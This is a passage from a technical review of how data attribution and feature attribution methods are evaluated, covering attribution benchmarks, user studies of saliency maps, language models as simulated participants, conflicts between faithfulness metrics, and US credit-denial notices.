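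The fix worked less well on CATT's second task, in which the model learns invented rules for sending objects to one of two queues. The best gradient method reached an average recall of only 0.55, while BM25 scored 1.00 because each rule has its own vocabulary. CATT is useful for finding where gradient methods fail, but its documents may overstate how well keyword search works on text without such distinctive words.

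### Documents that state a fact and documents that teach it

The researchers then tested the fix on FTRACE by retraining. They chose 50 facts that the language model mT5-small had learned from 1.56 million training examples. According to the benchmark's annotations, 11,522 of these examples state one of the 50 facts. For each method, the researchers removed 11,522 examples according to its ranking, retrained the model and compared its accuracy on the 50 facts with that of models retrained on all the data.

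| Examples removed | Share of annotated examples removed | Fall in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| All annotated examples | 100% | 9 |
| BM25's choice | 76% | 15 |
| TRAK's choice | 13% | 8 |
| TRAK's choice, log-odds | 24% | 40 |
| EK-FAC's choice | 17% | 30 |
| EK-FAC's choice, log-odds | 27% | 44 |

Removing every example that the annotations list for these facts lowered accuracy much less than removing the examples selected with EK-FAC, even though the latter left most of the annotated examples in place. According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, the highest-ranked examples include ones that teach the model how to answer a type of question. Consistent with this, removing the examples selected with log-odds also lowered accuracy on other facts of the same type, by 8 to 15 points. Accuracy on the 50 chosen facts fell about three times as much, so the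 removed examples also had an effect specific to those facts.

Jiao and colleagues saw the same reversal. On FTRACE, BM25 found far more of the annotated examples than LESS did, but all three models gave fewer correct answers when retrained without LESS's top ten examples than without BM25's. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy was 29% without LESS's examples and 39% without BM25's. A low score on FTRACE is therefore weak evidence that a method has failed to find the causes of an answer. The benchmark is more useful to someone who wants to find a source for the answer.

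### Why success on one task may not carry over

A task may use only part of what an attribution method is supposed to provide. For mislabelled examples, the usual score is self-influence, the estimated effect of a training example on the model's loss on that same example:

$$\mathcal{I}(z,z)=-\nabla_\theta L(z)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z)$$

Giving a mislabelled example extra weight makes a large difference to how well the model fits it, because little else in the data supports the wrong label, whereas many similar examples help the model fit an ordinary one. This effect is called self-influence. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, tested this by changing 10% of the labels in several image collections and checking how many of the changed examples ranked near the top by self-influence. In the original MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits,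 they judged 16 of the 20 images with the highest self-influence to be mislabelled or ambiguous.

Finding mislabelled examples by their self-influence is useful for cleaning data, but the self-influence formula doesn't include a test prediction, so a method can pass without being able to identify which training images led the model to classify a particular 3 as an 8. Much of the signal may come from how badly the model fits each example. With cross-entropy, the gradient contains the factor $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the example's label, so self-influence contains $(1-p)^2$. If the model gives a wrong label a probability of 0.05 and a right one 0.95, this factor is 361 times larger for the wrong label. Ranking the examples by their loss would use much the same information, so it is the obvious baseline. Zhu and Cangelosi prefer self-influence because it has a firmer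 theoretical basis.

Some methods can also detect wrong labels without any information about what the trained model learned. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, computed attribution scores from untrained networks with random weights. They flipped 10% of the labels in sets of 1,000 images and measured how well the scores separated wrong labels from right ones. TRAK, influence functions and TracIn, which compares gradients at several points in training, all did better than chance. Gradients in an untrained network still reflect similarities between images, which may be enough to show that an image labelled "cat" resembles the images of dogs.

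They found something similar for data selection. They scored the WikiText-2 training passages with TRAK, using GPT-2 both before and after fine-tuning on those passages, and kept the top 60% each time. The two selections trained the model about equally well, and both beat a random one. This saves developers a training run. But scores from a model that had not yet trained on the passages cannot describe what it learned from them, so good selection is weak evidence of accurate attribution. LDS did not reveal the problem either, since it was 0.18 for the scores from before fine-tuning and 0.16 for those from after.

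Finally, results depend on tuning and sampling choices that have little to do with the quality of the attribution. In the pre-training task, Jiao and colleagues added random noise to the scores before selecting the top passages, to make the selection more varied. A bad noise setting could make a method worse than random selection, and the best setting differed between the early and the later model. Papers often use such techniques for their own method but not for the methods they compare it with, so a reported improvement may come from the sampling. On CATT, keeping more of each gradient raised TRAK's average recall without distractors from 0.36 to 0.76.

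Small changes to the wording or format of the reference examples can also change which training data is selected. In *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, Gu, Pang and Shen (2026) made five versions of the same reference examples with such changes and selected the top 5% of the training data for each version. They compared the selections by Jaccard similarity, the number of examples in both selections divided by the number in either. For LESS with LLaMA-2-7B, the average similarity was 69% on BBH but only 23% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text. Two selections with a similarity of 23% share about 37% of their examples. The HellaSwag versions differed only in the wording of the instructions.

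These differences are not necessarily errors. A model may respond differently to two wordings, so the influential examples could differ too, and two different selections may train a model equally well. Gu and colleagues' own method, which combines gradients from a single layer with text similarity, raised the average similarity from 48% to 58% for this model. It beat random selection by 2.1 points on average with LLaMA-2-7B and by 1.0 with Qwen3-4B. Because these gains are small, developers comparing selection methods should repeat the comparison with several wordings of the reference examples.

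## Judgement and performance of human users

Some tests involve people because a doctor or loan applicant who receives an explanation has to understand it, whereas attribution scores can be used to clean a data set or prune a network without anyone understanding them. "Human evaluation" covers at least four different measurements, and the same explanation can do well on one and badly on another. An example is a heat map that correctly highlights the snow when a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them.

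| Measurement | What people do | Likely result for the snow map | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Say how clear, convincing or satisfying the explanation is | Poor, because people would look at the dog | Plausibility |
| Annotation overlap | Mark the part of the input that they consider relevant | A miss | Plausibility |
| Forward simulation | Predict the model's output on new inputs | Good, once they notice the snow | Understanding, with some bearing on faithfulness |
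| Team accuracy | Make a decision with the model's help | Good, if they learn to doubt the label "husky" on snowy pictures | Usefulness for that decision |

### Ratings and confirmation bias

Ratings usually come from questionnaires. For example, in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) asked people how much they agreed that heat maps were useful for evaluating an image classifier. People tend to prefer explanations that match how they would have solved the task themselves, which is a form of confirmation bias. This bias puts faithful explanations of a badly behaved model at a disadvantage, because the model's real reasons look silly.

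Researchers also tend to favor attributions that look right to them. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) discusses a paper that recommends an attribution method because it alone scored "favorite" as positive and "used to be" as negative in the phrase "used to be my favorite". A person would read the phrase that way, but the classifier may not have. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that some popular methods produced convincing-looking maps that depended on neither the model nor its training data, much like the output of an edge detector.

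People may not notice when a heat map has misled them. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) reports a test in which 50 people used heat maps to judge which of two concepts mattered more to a classifier. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and they were very confident roughly as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

Asking people to rate several qualities of an explanation separately may add little information. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026), 167 people rated 85 counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would alter the prediction. Five questions covered accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction. A single underlying factor accounted for 74% of the variation in the answers, so people may have based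 all five ratings on one overall impression. Raters also agreed little with one another.

Trust ratings are even harder to interpret, since more trust is desirable only if the model is trustworthy. A good explanation of the husky classifier should lower trust. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which explanations raised trust even when they were wrong, and others in which nonsensical explanations lowered it.

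### Relevance ratings for training documents

For training data attribution, raters judge whether a retrieved document is relevant to the model's output. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches a model's training data for passages with the same wording as its reply. One expert rated the top five documents for each of 98 conversations on a scale from 0 (different topic) to 3 (direct match). The ratings averaged 1.90 for the first document and 1.43 across the top five.

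GPT-4o then rated the documents. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the expert's and were used to tune the tool further. The correlation may be slightly too high, because the judging model and its instructions were chosen for how well the resulting ratings agreed with the expert's.

Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the reply. A document's relevance and its influence can differ completely. For example, a rater would give a relevance score of 0 to the text about caciocavallo cheese that helped teach a model its wrong answer about Pietro Ferrero. Li and colleagues also present their language-model ratings as a supplement to LDS and tail-patch scores, and note that the judging model may have its own biases.

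### Overlap with human annotations

Annotation overlap requires people only once, to mark the relevant part of each input. A program then compares the marks with the attribution scores. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) describes the common versions for images. In the pointing game, a heat map scores a hit if its highest point lies inside the box a person drew around the object. Intersection over union divides the area shared by the box and the highlighted region by the total area they cover.

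These scores can mislead because the model may not use the same evidence as the annotator. Ju and colleagues tested this with a reading-comprehension model that chooses one of four answers to a question about a text. The model was right 65.7% of the time. When they deleted the question, it still gave its original answer in 64.0% of cases, far more often than the 25% expected from random choice. A faithful attribution method would often give the question a low score and be penalised for it, because any annotator would mark the question as essential.

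Ju and colleagues concede that agreement with annotators has some value as evidence. Most attribution methods don't use the annotations, so the agreement may come from the model, but it can also come from the picture alone. A program that finds the most prominent object in a photograph would do well in the pointing game without access to the classifier.

### Predicting what the model will do

In forward simulation, people study some of a model's predictions and then predict its output on new inputs. The correct answer is the model's actual output, even when the model is wrong, so an explanation doesn't score well just for looking sensible. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested six attribution methods this way with 1,150 people recruited online.

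1. The participant sees five images, each with the model's prediction and a heat map.
2. The participant predicts the model's output for seven new images, without heat maps.
3. Both steps are repeated twice with new images.

Participants must not see the maps in the second step because the maps could give away the answer. If a method always highlighted the left side for "husky" and the right side for "wolf", participants could infer the prediction from the map without learning anything about how the model works. In two of the three tasks, Colin and colleagues also chose the images so that the model misclassified about half of them, which meant that participants who simply recognised the animal would do badly.

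Each person worked with maps from one attribution method, maps that highlight eye-catching areas without using the model, or no maps. A method's score is its group's accuracy divided by that of the group without maps. In the husky task, people who had trained with Grad-CAM, which makes coarse maps from a network's last convolutional layer, averaged 82.5% accuracy. People without maps averaged 61.6%, so Grad-CAM scored 1.34.

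| Maps shown in training | Husky or wolf | Two families of leaves | Two species of fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Maps that ignore the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad helped users significantly in the husky task, where the classifier relied on the background. Ratings and annotation overlap would penalise a faithful map for this kind of model. In the leaf task, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped significantly, but the scores are too close to rank the methods.

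None of the attribution methods helped participants with the fox images. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heat map shows where the important evidence is but not what it is. Knowing that a model uses the ears helps little without knowing whether it responds to pointed or round ones. In line with this, the maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike.

If attribution maps help people predict a model's behaviour after the maps are removed, the maps probably conveyed something true about that behaviour. Forward simulation is therefore more relevant to faithfulness than ratings are. A lack of improvement is less informative, because a faithful map may be too complicated to learn from or may leave out what people need to know.

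### How correct an explanation has to be

Colin and colleagues compared methods whose maps differ in sharpness and complexity as well as faithfulness. Baer and colleagues instead built artificial explanations that differed only in correctness. Their participants saw curves of 200 points, each a random walk with a peak (Class A) or a valley (Class B), 30 points long, added somewhere along it. The random walk had bumps of similar size, so it was hard to tell which one determined the class without the heat map.

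Baer and colleagues used a simulated AI instead of a trained model. It always classified the curve by the added peak or valley, so they knew the correct explanation exactly. To make a heat map less correct, they shifted the highlighted area sideways until only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the right region.

Each of the 200 participants was randomly assigned to one of the four levels of correctness. They made 20 training predictions, with feedback on the AI's decision after each one, and then 20 test predictions without feedback. The heat map stayed visible throughout, but it could not reveal the answer because it showed only where the important feature was, not whether it was a peak or a valley.

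| Correctness of heat map | People | Average test accuracy | Standard deviation | People who described the AI's rule correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 points | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 points | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 points | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 points | 2 |

Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% correctness than at 100%, and significantly lower at 70% than at 85%. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. The estimated loss was 6.6 points, but the 95% interval ran from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7, so mild errors may reduce accuracy considerably or not at all. The interval was wide partly because people in the 100% group differed from one another more than Baer and colleagues had assumed when they chose the sample size.

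Participants' accuracy did not fall meaningfully further when map correctness dropped from 70% to 55%, and the data rule out a loss of 10 points or more. Baer and colleagues see this as a sign of a threshold between 100% and 70%. But guessing gives 50% accuracy, so participants at the 70% level could lose only 4.4 points before reaching chance. An easier task, in which people still did well with 70% correct maps, would better test whether further errors matter.

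With fully correct heat maps, 23 of the 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 test predictions right, while many of the others stayed near chance, a split that the averages don't show. At 70% and 55% correctness, nobody got more than 15 right. Errors in the heat maps therefore seem to have reduced the number of people who worked out how to use them, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

Accurate prediction did not guarantee that people understood the rule. Of the 23 participants who predicted accurately, 12 described the rule correctly, nine described a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Some of the other 11 may have learned the rule without being able to put it into words.

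Self-ratings were a poor guide to performance. At 55% correctness, 37% of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group's accuracy was close to guessing. With fully correct maps, 59% agreed. Ratings correlated with accuracy at 0.28 to 0.43 in the fully correct group, but mostly near zero in the other three. These are exploratory results from groups of about 50. If they hold up, ratings are least informative when a developer does not know whether the explanations are correct, as is usually the case.

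Every group saw a heat map, so the experiment cannot show whether a 70% correct map is worse than no map. The errors were also all simple shifts, whereas real attribution methods may produce scattered noise.

### The accuracy of a person working with a model

Team accuracy measures how well people do a job with the model's help. Nguyen and colleagues showed 320 members of the public a photograph, a classifier's label for it and the classifier's confidence. Some also saw an explanation, and everyone had to decide whether the label was right. The explanations were:

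- a Grad-CAM map;
- a map from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for a small set of pixels that keeps the classifier's confidence high;
- a map from a separate program that finds the most prominent object and does not use the classifier;
- three similar training images with the same label.

| Shown with the label and confidence | Everyday ImageNet photographs | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
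| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On the everyday photographs, similar images helped most, and the map that does not use the classifier did about as well as Grad-CAM. Team accuracy therefore did not show whether a map depended on the classifier.

On dog breeds, Extremal Perturbation and similar images made people significantly less accurate. About two thirds of the labels in this experiment were wrong, half of them because Nguyen and colleagues had made tiny changes to the images to fool the classifier. Someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, more than any group achieved on the dogs. Most of the explanations made people more willing to accept a label, which tends to lower scores when most labels are wrong.

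Nguyen and colleagues also estimated team accuracy for unaltered dog pictures, weighted by how often the classifier is right in practice. Similar images now gave the highest accuracy, 82.9%, against 81.1% for a rule that accepts a label whenever the classifier is confident enough. Whether an explanation helps can depend on how often the model is wrong, so the error rate in a study has to match the rate in the intended use.

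The persuasive effect also occurs in language tasks. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations led people to accept more of a model's answers, whether they were right or wrong. The harm may also persist after the explanations are removed. Baer and colleagues describe an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues in which incorrect explanations made people worse at recognising architectural styles, even when they later did it alone.

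### Comparisons with automatic metrics

Nguyen and colleagues found little evidence that deletion scores or the pointing game predict how well people perform, so these scores do not look like a substitute for user studies. For Grad-CAM on everyday photographs, the correlation between overlap scores and team accuracy was at most 0.22, and in the other cases it lay between −0.12 and 0.07. The true relationship may be somewhat stronger, because on average only about two people saw each combination of image and explanation, which makes the accuracy figures noisy and weakens any measured correlation.

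Colin and colleagues compared each method's usefulness in forward simulation with its deletion score and found no clear relationship, and possibly a negative one. This does not prove that faithfulness is unimportant to users, because deletion is a flawed measure of faithfulness and they compared only six methods.

Kares and colleagues compared ratings, user performance and automatic metrics in one experiment. They assigned 166 people with degrees in information or communication technology to Grad-CAM, LIME or Guided Backpropagation. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants looked at heat maps for three images, estimated how accurate the classifier was on that class, and predicted which of six other images it would classify correctly.

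| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, from 1 to 5 | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Average error in estimated accuracy | 18.1 points | 20.3 points | 21.3 points |
| Wrong predictions about single images | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Best on how many of seven automatic metrics | 2 | 4 | 1 |

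Satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly between the groups. Grad-CAM led to significantly better estimates of accuracy than LIME or Guided Backpropagation, and to fewer wrong predictions than LIME. However, Guided Backpropagation scored best on most of the automatic metrics. The questionnaires therefore gave no basis for choosing a method, and the tests of user performance favoured a different method from most of the automatic metrics.

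Kares and colleagues also checked whether people did better on the classes where a metric gave better values. They did for deletion in two of the three groups, but for several other metrics the relationship was reversed. There were only 12 classes, so a few that were easy or hard to judge for other reasons could have produced these patterns.

Heat maps did worse than similar training images, and such results are common. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review of studies on saliency maps, found that other types of explanation usually did better. Deletion and the pointing game cannot show this because they only compare heat maps with each other.

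### The case for testing with people

The main argument for user studies is that most explanations are meant to help people, and only a test with people can show whether they do. Colin and colleagues point out that a complete list of a model's parameters would be a perfectly faithful explanation that nobody could use. A very simple explanation might be easy to follow but wrong. Forward simulation penalises both unusable and wrong explanations, while a faithfulness metric detects only the wrong ones.

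Jacovi and Goldberg's objection still stands, since their punctuation example shows that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. Such an explanation may be acceptable in a tool that only has to warn people about doubtful answers. But a rejected loan applicant has asked for the actual reasons, so the explanation they receive needs to pass a test of faithfulness as well as a test with users.

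The participants and the task also have to resemble the intended users and use. Nguyen and colleagues repeated their test with 11 machine-learning researchers. The six who saw similar images averaged 76.7%, and the five who saw Grad-CAM maps averaged 68.0%. Members of the public had also scored higher with similar images, but so small a group of researchers is weak evidence that experts and beginners need the same explanations.

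### What user studies cost

Comparing ten attribution methods on five data sets would take 2,500 participants with 50 people per condition, about as many as Baer and colleagues used. Groups without explanations would add 250. Baer and colleagues paid £3 per person for a study that typically took 12 minutes, and Kares and colleagues paid £6 for one that took 28 minutes. At those rates, the 2,500 participants would cost between £7,500 and £15,000. Colin and colleagues used only 30 people per condition and put the cost at about $50 for each method and scenario.

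Studies with human users cost much more when they must detect small differences. Baer and colleagues calculated that 50 people per group would give them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8.6 percentage points. Detecting half that difference takes about four times as many people, or 10,000 for the same comparison. Developers also cannot repeat such a study after every small change to a method, as they can with a deletion test.

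### Language models as simulated participants

Some researchers have tried replacing human participants with language models. *ConSim* (2025) uses them in forward simulation to compare explanations that are based on concepts rather than single words. It presents the results as an approximation that can show which human studies are worth paying for.

*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) tested how well language models approximate human participants by giving 14 models adapted versions of five published user studies and comparing their results with the human ones. The studies covered improving a classifier, learning a rule, deciding when to rely on a model, acting on advice after a rejected loan, and choosing films. The rank correlation averaged 0.65 and ranged from 0.31 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.88 for GPT-5 mini.

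This is weaker evidence than it seems, because three of the five studies had only three conditions. A random ranking of three items correlates positively with the correct ranking half the time and matches it exactly one time in six. Most of the 14 models agreed with the human results in most studies, which is better evidence, but models trained on similar data are likely to make similar mistakes.

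Kenny and colleagues explain when a simulated ranking should be right. Let $\mu(\xi)$ be the average human result with explanation $\xi$, and $\epsilon(\xi)$ the error in the simulated average. The order of two explanations is certain to survive if

$$|\epsilon(\xi_i)-\epsilon(\xi_j)|<|\mu(\xi_i)-\mu(\xi_j)|.$$

A model that overrates every explanation equally still ranks them correctly, but unequal errors can change the ranking. In the rule-learning study, people averaged 63.6% with counterfactual explanations and 61.4% with causal ones. If a simulation overestimated these figures by 2 and 5 points respectively, it would give 65.6% and 66.4%, and wrongly rank causal explanations higher.

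Simulation should therefore work best for comparing very different kinds of explanation, such as heat maps and similar examples. Comparing two attribution methods that produce similar-looking maps is harder, but this is the comparison researchers most often want to make. In the study on improving a classifier, where the human results were close, the rankings from two of the Claude models had a correlation of −0.5 with the human ranking. Simulation failed for a different reason on a task in which people classified short biographies, because the language models were so accurate without explanations that adding them could improve the results only slightly.

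*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) argues more generally that language models cannot stand in for people in situations too far from their training data, even if they reproduce the results of familiar experiments. Judging a new type of explanation may well be such a situation. Kenny and colleagues suggest using simulations alongside existing metrics to choose the most promising explanations for user studies, not to replace those studies.

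## Why metrics disagree about what is important

Two metrics that are both meant to measure faithfulness can still rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Noise and badly chosen replacement values cause some of these conflicts, but others would remain even if every measurement were exact, because the metrics measure different things.

### A reversal without measurement error

Suppose a model has three features and its output is

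$$s=0.5\max(x_1,x_2)+0.3\,x_3.$$

Every feature equals 1, so the full output is 0.8. Removing a feature sets it to 0. $x_1$ and $x_2$ could stand for "superb" and "brilliant" in a film review. Either word alone contributes the full 0.5, and adding the other doesn't change the output.

Now compare an explanation that names only $x_1$ with one that names only $x_3$.

| Feature named | Output with only this feature | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Output without this feature | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
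|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| $x_3$ | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The explanation that names $x_1$ does better on sufficiency, and the one that names $x_3$ does better on comprehensiveness. We know the model's formula and nothing here is random, so a better experiment could not resolve this disagreement.

The same model also produces a reversal within a single metric. Removing the features one at a time gives effects of (0, 0, 0.3), while the Shapley values are (0.25, 0.25, 0.3). Infidelity measures the squared difference between the drop the scores predict and the actual drop.

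| Features removed | Actual drop | Squared error, single-removal effects | Squared error, Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| $x_3$ | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

If the experimenter removes one feature at a time, the single-removal effects have an infidelity of 0 and the Shapley values have an infidelity of about 0.04. If the experimenter always removes $x_1$ and $x_2$ together, the Shapley values have an infidelity of 0 and the single-removal effects have one of 0.25. In a mix of the two tests, the Shapley values have the lower infidelity if more than a seventh of the removals are joint, but the model does not determine what that share should be.

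### What "important" can mean

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness differ because a feature can be enough for an output without being necessary for it. In the example, $x_1$ is enough for most of the output but isn't necessary for it. Sufficiency is relevant to a doctor checking whether a diagnosis has adequate medical support, while necessity is relevant to a developer checking whether the diagnosis would change without a hospital's timestamp.

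Infidelity gave two results because a feature can matter in combination with others but not alone. Duplicated training documents raise the same problem, because leave-one-out retraining can give each copy an effect of zero. These scores correctly show someone who only wants a smaller data set that either copy can be safely deleted. But they would lead someone who has to remove the information from the model to keep both copies, when that person needs to find both.

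Metrics also differ in whether they account for an effect's direction. If we add a word such as "thin" to the model as a fourth feature, with the term $-0.2\,x_4$, the full output falls to 0.6, and removing $x_4$ raises it to 0.8. An explanation that names $x_4$ therefore has a comprehensiveness of −0.2, worse than the 0 for naming $x_1$. A metric that uses the absolute change gives $x_4$ a score of 0.2 and ranks it above $x_1$. CPR and CMD differ in a similar way for circuits.

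### Taking a metric apart

Shanklin and colleagues call two metrics rank-non-equivalent if, for some model and input, they rank two explanations in opposite orders. They prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness are rank-non-equivalent to one another, using a single model with four features and a full output of 20. The next table shows three sets of scores for this model. Infidelity removes one feature at a time, and the other two metrics use the two features with the highest scores.

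| Attribution scores | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each set of scores ranks first on one metric. The scores (12, 3, 2, 1) equal the effects of removing each feature alone, yet they rank last on the other two metrics. These reversals occur even though adding a feature never lowers this model's output. The proof shows that reversals can happen, but how often they happen in trained models is an empirical question.

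To locate the source of a reversal, Shanklin and colleagues divide a metric into three parts:

$$\mathrm{Faith}(e;x,s)=\mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu}\bigl[\ell(\omega;s)\bigr]$$

Here $e$ is the explanation of the output $s$ at input $x$. The distribution $\nu$ determines which altered inputs the metric compares with the original. The rule $\ell$ determines what counts as a good result in each comparison, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the results into one number. They rewrite eight metrics in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. The table below shows six of the eight.

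| Metric | Comparison | Good result | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Remove the named features | Large drop | Single value |
| Area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) | Remove features in steps, highest score first | Large drop | Average |
| Prediction gap on important features | Add noise to the top features | Large change in either direction | Average |
| Sufficiency | Remove everything except the named features | Little or no drop | Single value |
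| Infidelity | Make random changes | Actual change close to the predicted one | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Remove random sets of a fixed size | Larger drops for sets with larger total scores | Correlation |

Comprehensiveness and AOPC, for example, differ only in the comparisons they use. The reversal between single-removal effects and Shapley values also came only from a change in comparisons, since infidelity scored and combined the comparisons in the same way. For the word "thin", the comparison stayed the same but the rule for a good result changed.

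The scheme covers tests that change the input but not the model. ROAR and the linear datamodeling score involve retraining, so they would need a more general scheme.

### Credit-denial notices

The three-part division is useful only if there is a way to justify one choice over another. Shanklin and colleagues apply the division to the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. Congress introduced this duty in 1976, partly to discourage discrimination and partly to help applicants improve their record or correct mistakes in it. The official interpretation of the rules requires the stated reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The duty still applies, although in 2025 the regulator withdrew two circulars that had applied it explicitly to complex algorithms.

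In 2022, researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a four-step procedure for choosing the reasons, and the bank later applied for a patent on it.

1. Group related features into factors that an applicant would recognise, such as credit history.
2. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
3. Use Shapley values to divide the difference in the log-odds of default between the applicant and the reference among the factors.
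4. Name a fixed number of factors with the largest values.

Shanklin and colleagues show that this procedure picks the notice with the highest possible score on a version of faithfulness correlation. They then examine two choices within the procedure, which reference profile to use and how to treat joint effects.

The choice of reference applicant can change which reason for a denial ranks first. Suppose each recent credit inquiry adds 0.5 to the log-odds of denial, as does each missing year of credit history, and a denied applicant has six inquiries and two years of history. If the reference is someone who barely qualified, with five inquiries and five years of history, the short history contributes more than the inquiries (1.5 versus 0.5). If the reference is a very strong applicant, with no inquiries and six years of history, the inquiries contribute more (3.0 versus 2.0).

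The legal setting gives some guidance on the choice of reference. A notice explains why the lender denied the application instead of approving it. This purpose and the aim of showing applicants where they fell short both favour a reference close to the approval threshold. The official interpretation also lists comparison with applicants at or slightly above the passing score as one acceptable method. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, although its published illustration uses a stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile of each feature. The case for a reference near the threshold is good but not conclusive, because the official interpretation also accepts a comparison with the average of all applicants.

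The treatment of joint effects is harder to justify. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of available credit together raise the log-odds by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. A past delinquency adds 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value gives each of the two interacting factors 2, so a notice limited to two reasons lists the delinquency and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the lender had the wrong figure for credit use, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

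Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this case but fail in another. If either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither would get any credit for the penalty, as in the $\max(x_1,x_2)$ problem. The legal requirement to state the principal reasons doesn't determine how to rank factors that act together, and Shanklin and colleagues leave the question open. They also leave for later work whether the setting justifies the procedure's rule for a good result and its use of a correlation.

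### Telling real differences from measurement error

In trained networks, a real difference between two metrics is mixed with noise and with side effects of the test. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, made an early attempt to measure how consistent such metrics are, using statistics that psychologists apply to questionnaires. They took one CIFAR-10 network and used deletion tests to rank four attribution methods and an edge detector separately on each of 10,000 images. Krippendorff's alpha measures how well the rankings agree across images:

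$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Identical rankings give 1 and random ones give about 0. The highest value in the study was 0.48, for deleting the 100 highest-scoring pixels, and researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. Without the edge detector, which did consistently badly in that test, alpha was 0.37.

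An accurate metric can have a low alpha. One attribution method may explain pictures of frogs better and another pictures of ships, and an accurate metric would then rank the two methods differently from image to image. Some of the inconsistency was probably noise, though. When Tomsett and colleagues replaced pixels with random colours instead of the average colour, alpha fell from 0.37 to 0.13. Averaging over many random colourings of each image would show how much of that fall came from chance.

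They also checked whether different metrics gave high scores to the same maps. Scores from the deletion test and from a test that changes one pixel at a time had correlations of 0.00 to 0.34, depending on the attribution method. Two versions of the deletion test with different replacement colours had correlations of 0.57 to 0.77, so changing the test affected the scores more than changing the colour.

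Deleting the highest-scoring pixels first and deleting the lowest-scoring first gave opposite rankings of the methods. The edge detector, which doesn't use the network, was among the best methods when the lowest-scoring pixels went first. Tomsett and colleagues give a plausible explanation. An edge detector gives low scores to large areas of uniform colour, and painting over those areas removes little information. When the highest-scoring pixels go first, painting over an edge with the average colour changes its contrast but leaves its outline visible, so the prediction falls less than it should. This part of the disagreement is a side effect of the filler, which fits with the two deletion orders agreeing much better when Rong and colleagues used a less detectable filler.

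Repeating a test with new random draws can reveal noise, and changing the filler can reveal some side effects. If two metrics still disagree after both checks, they may be measuring different things. Testing them on a model with a known formula can confirm this, as in the three-feature example.

### Explanations that disagree

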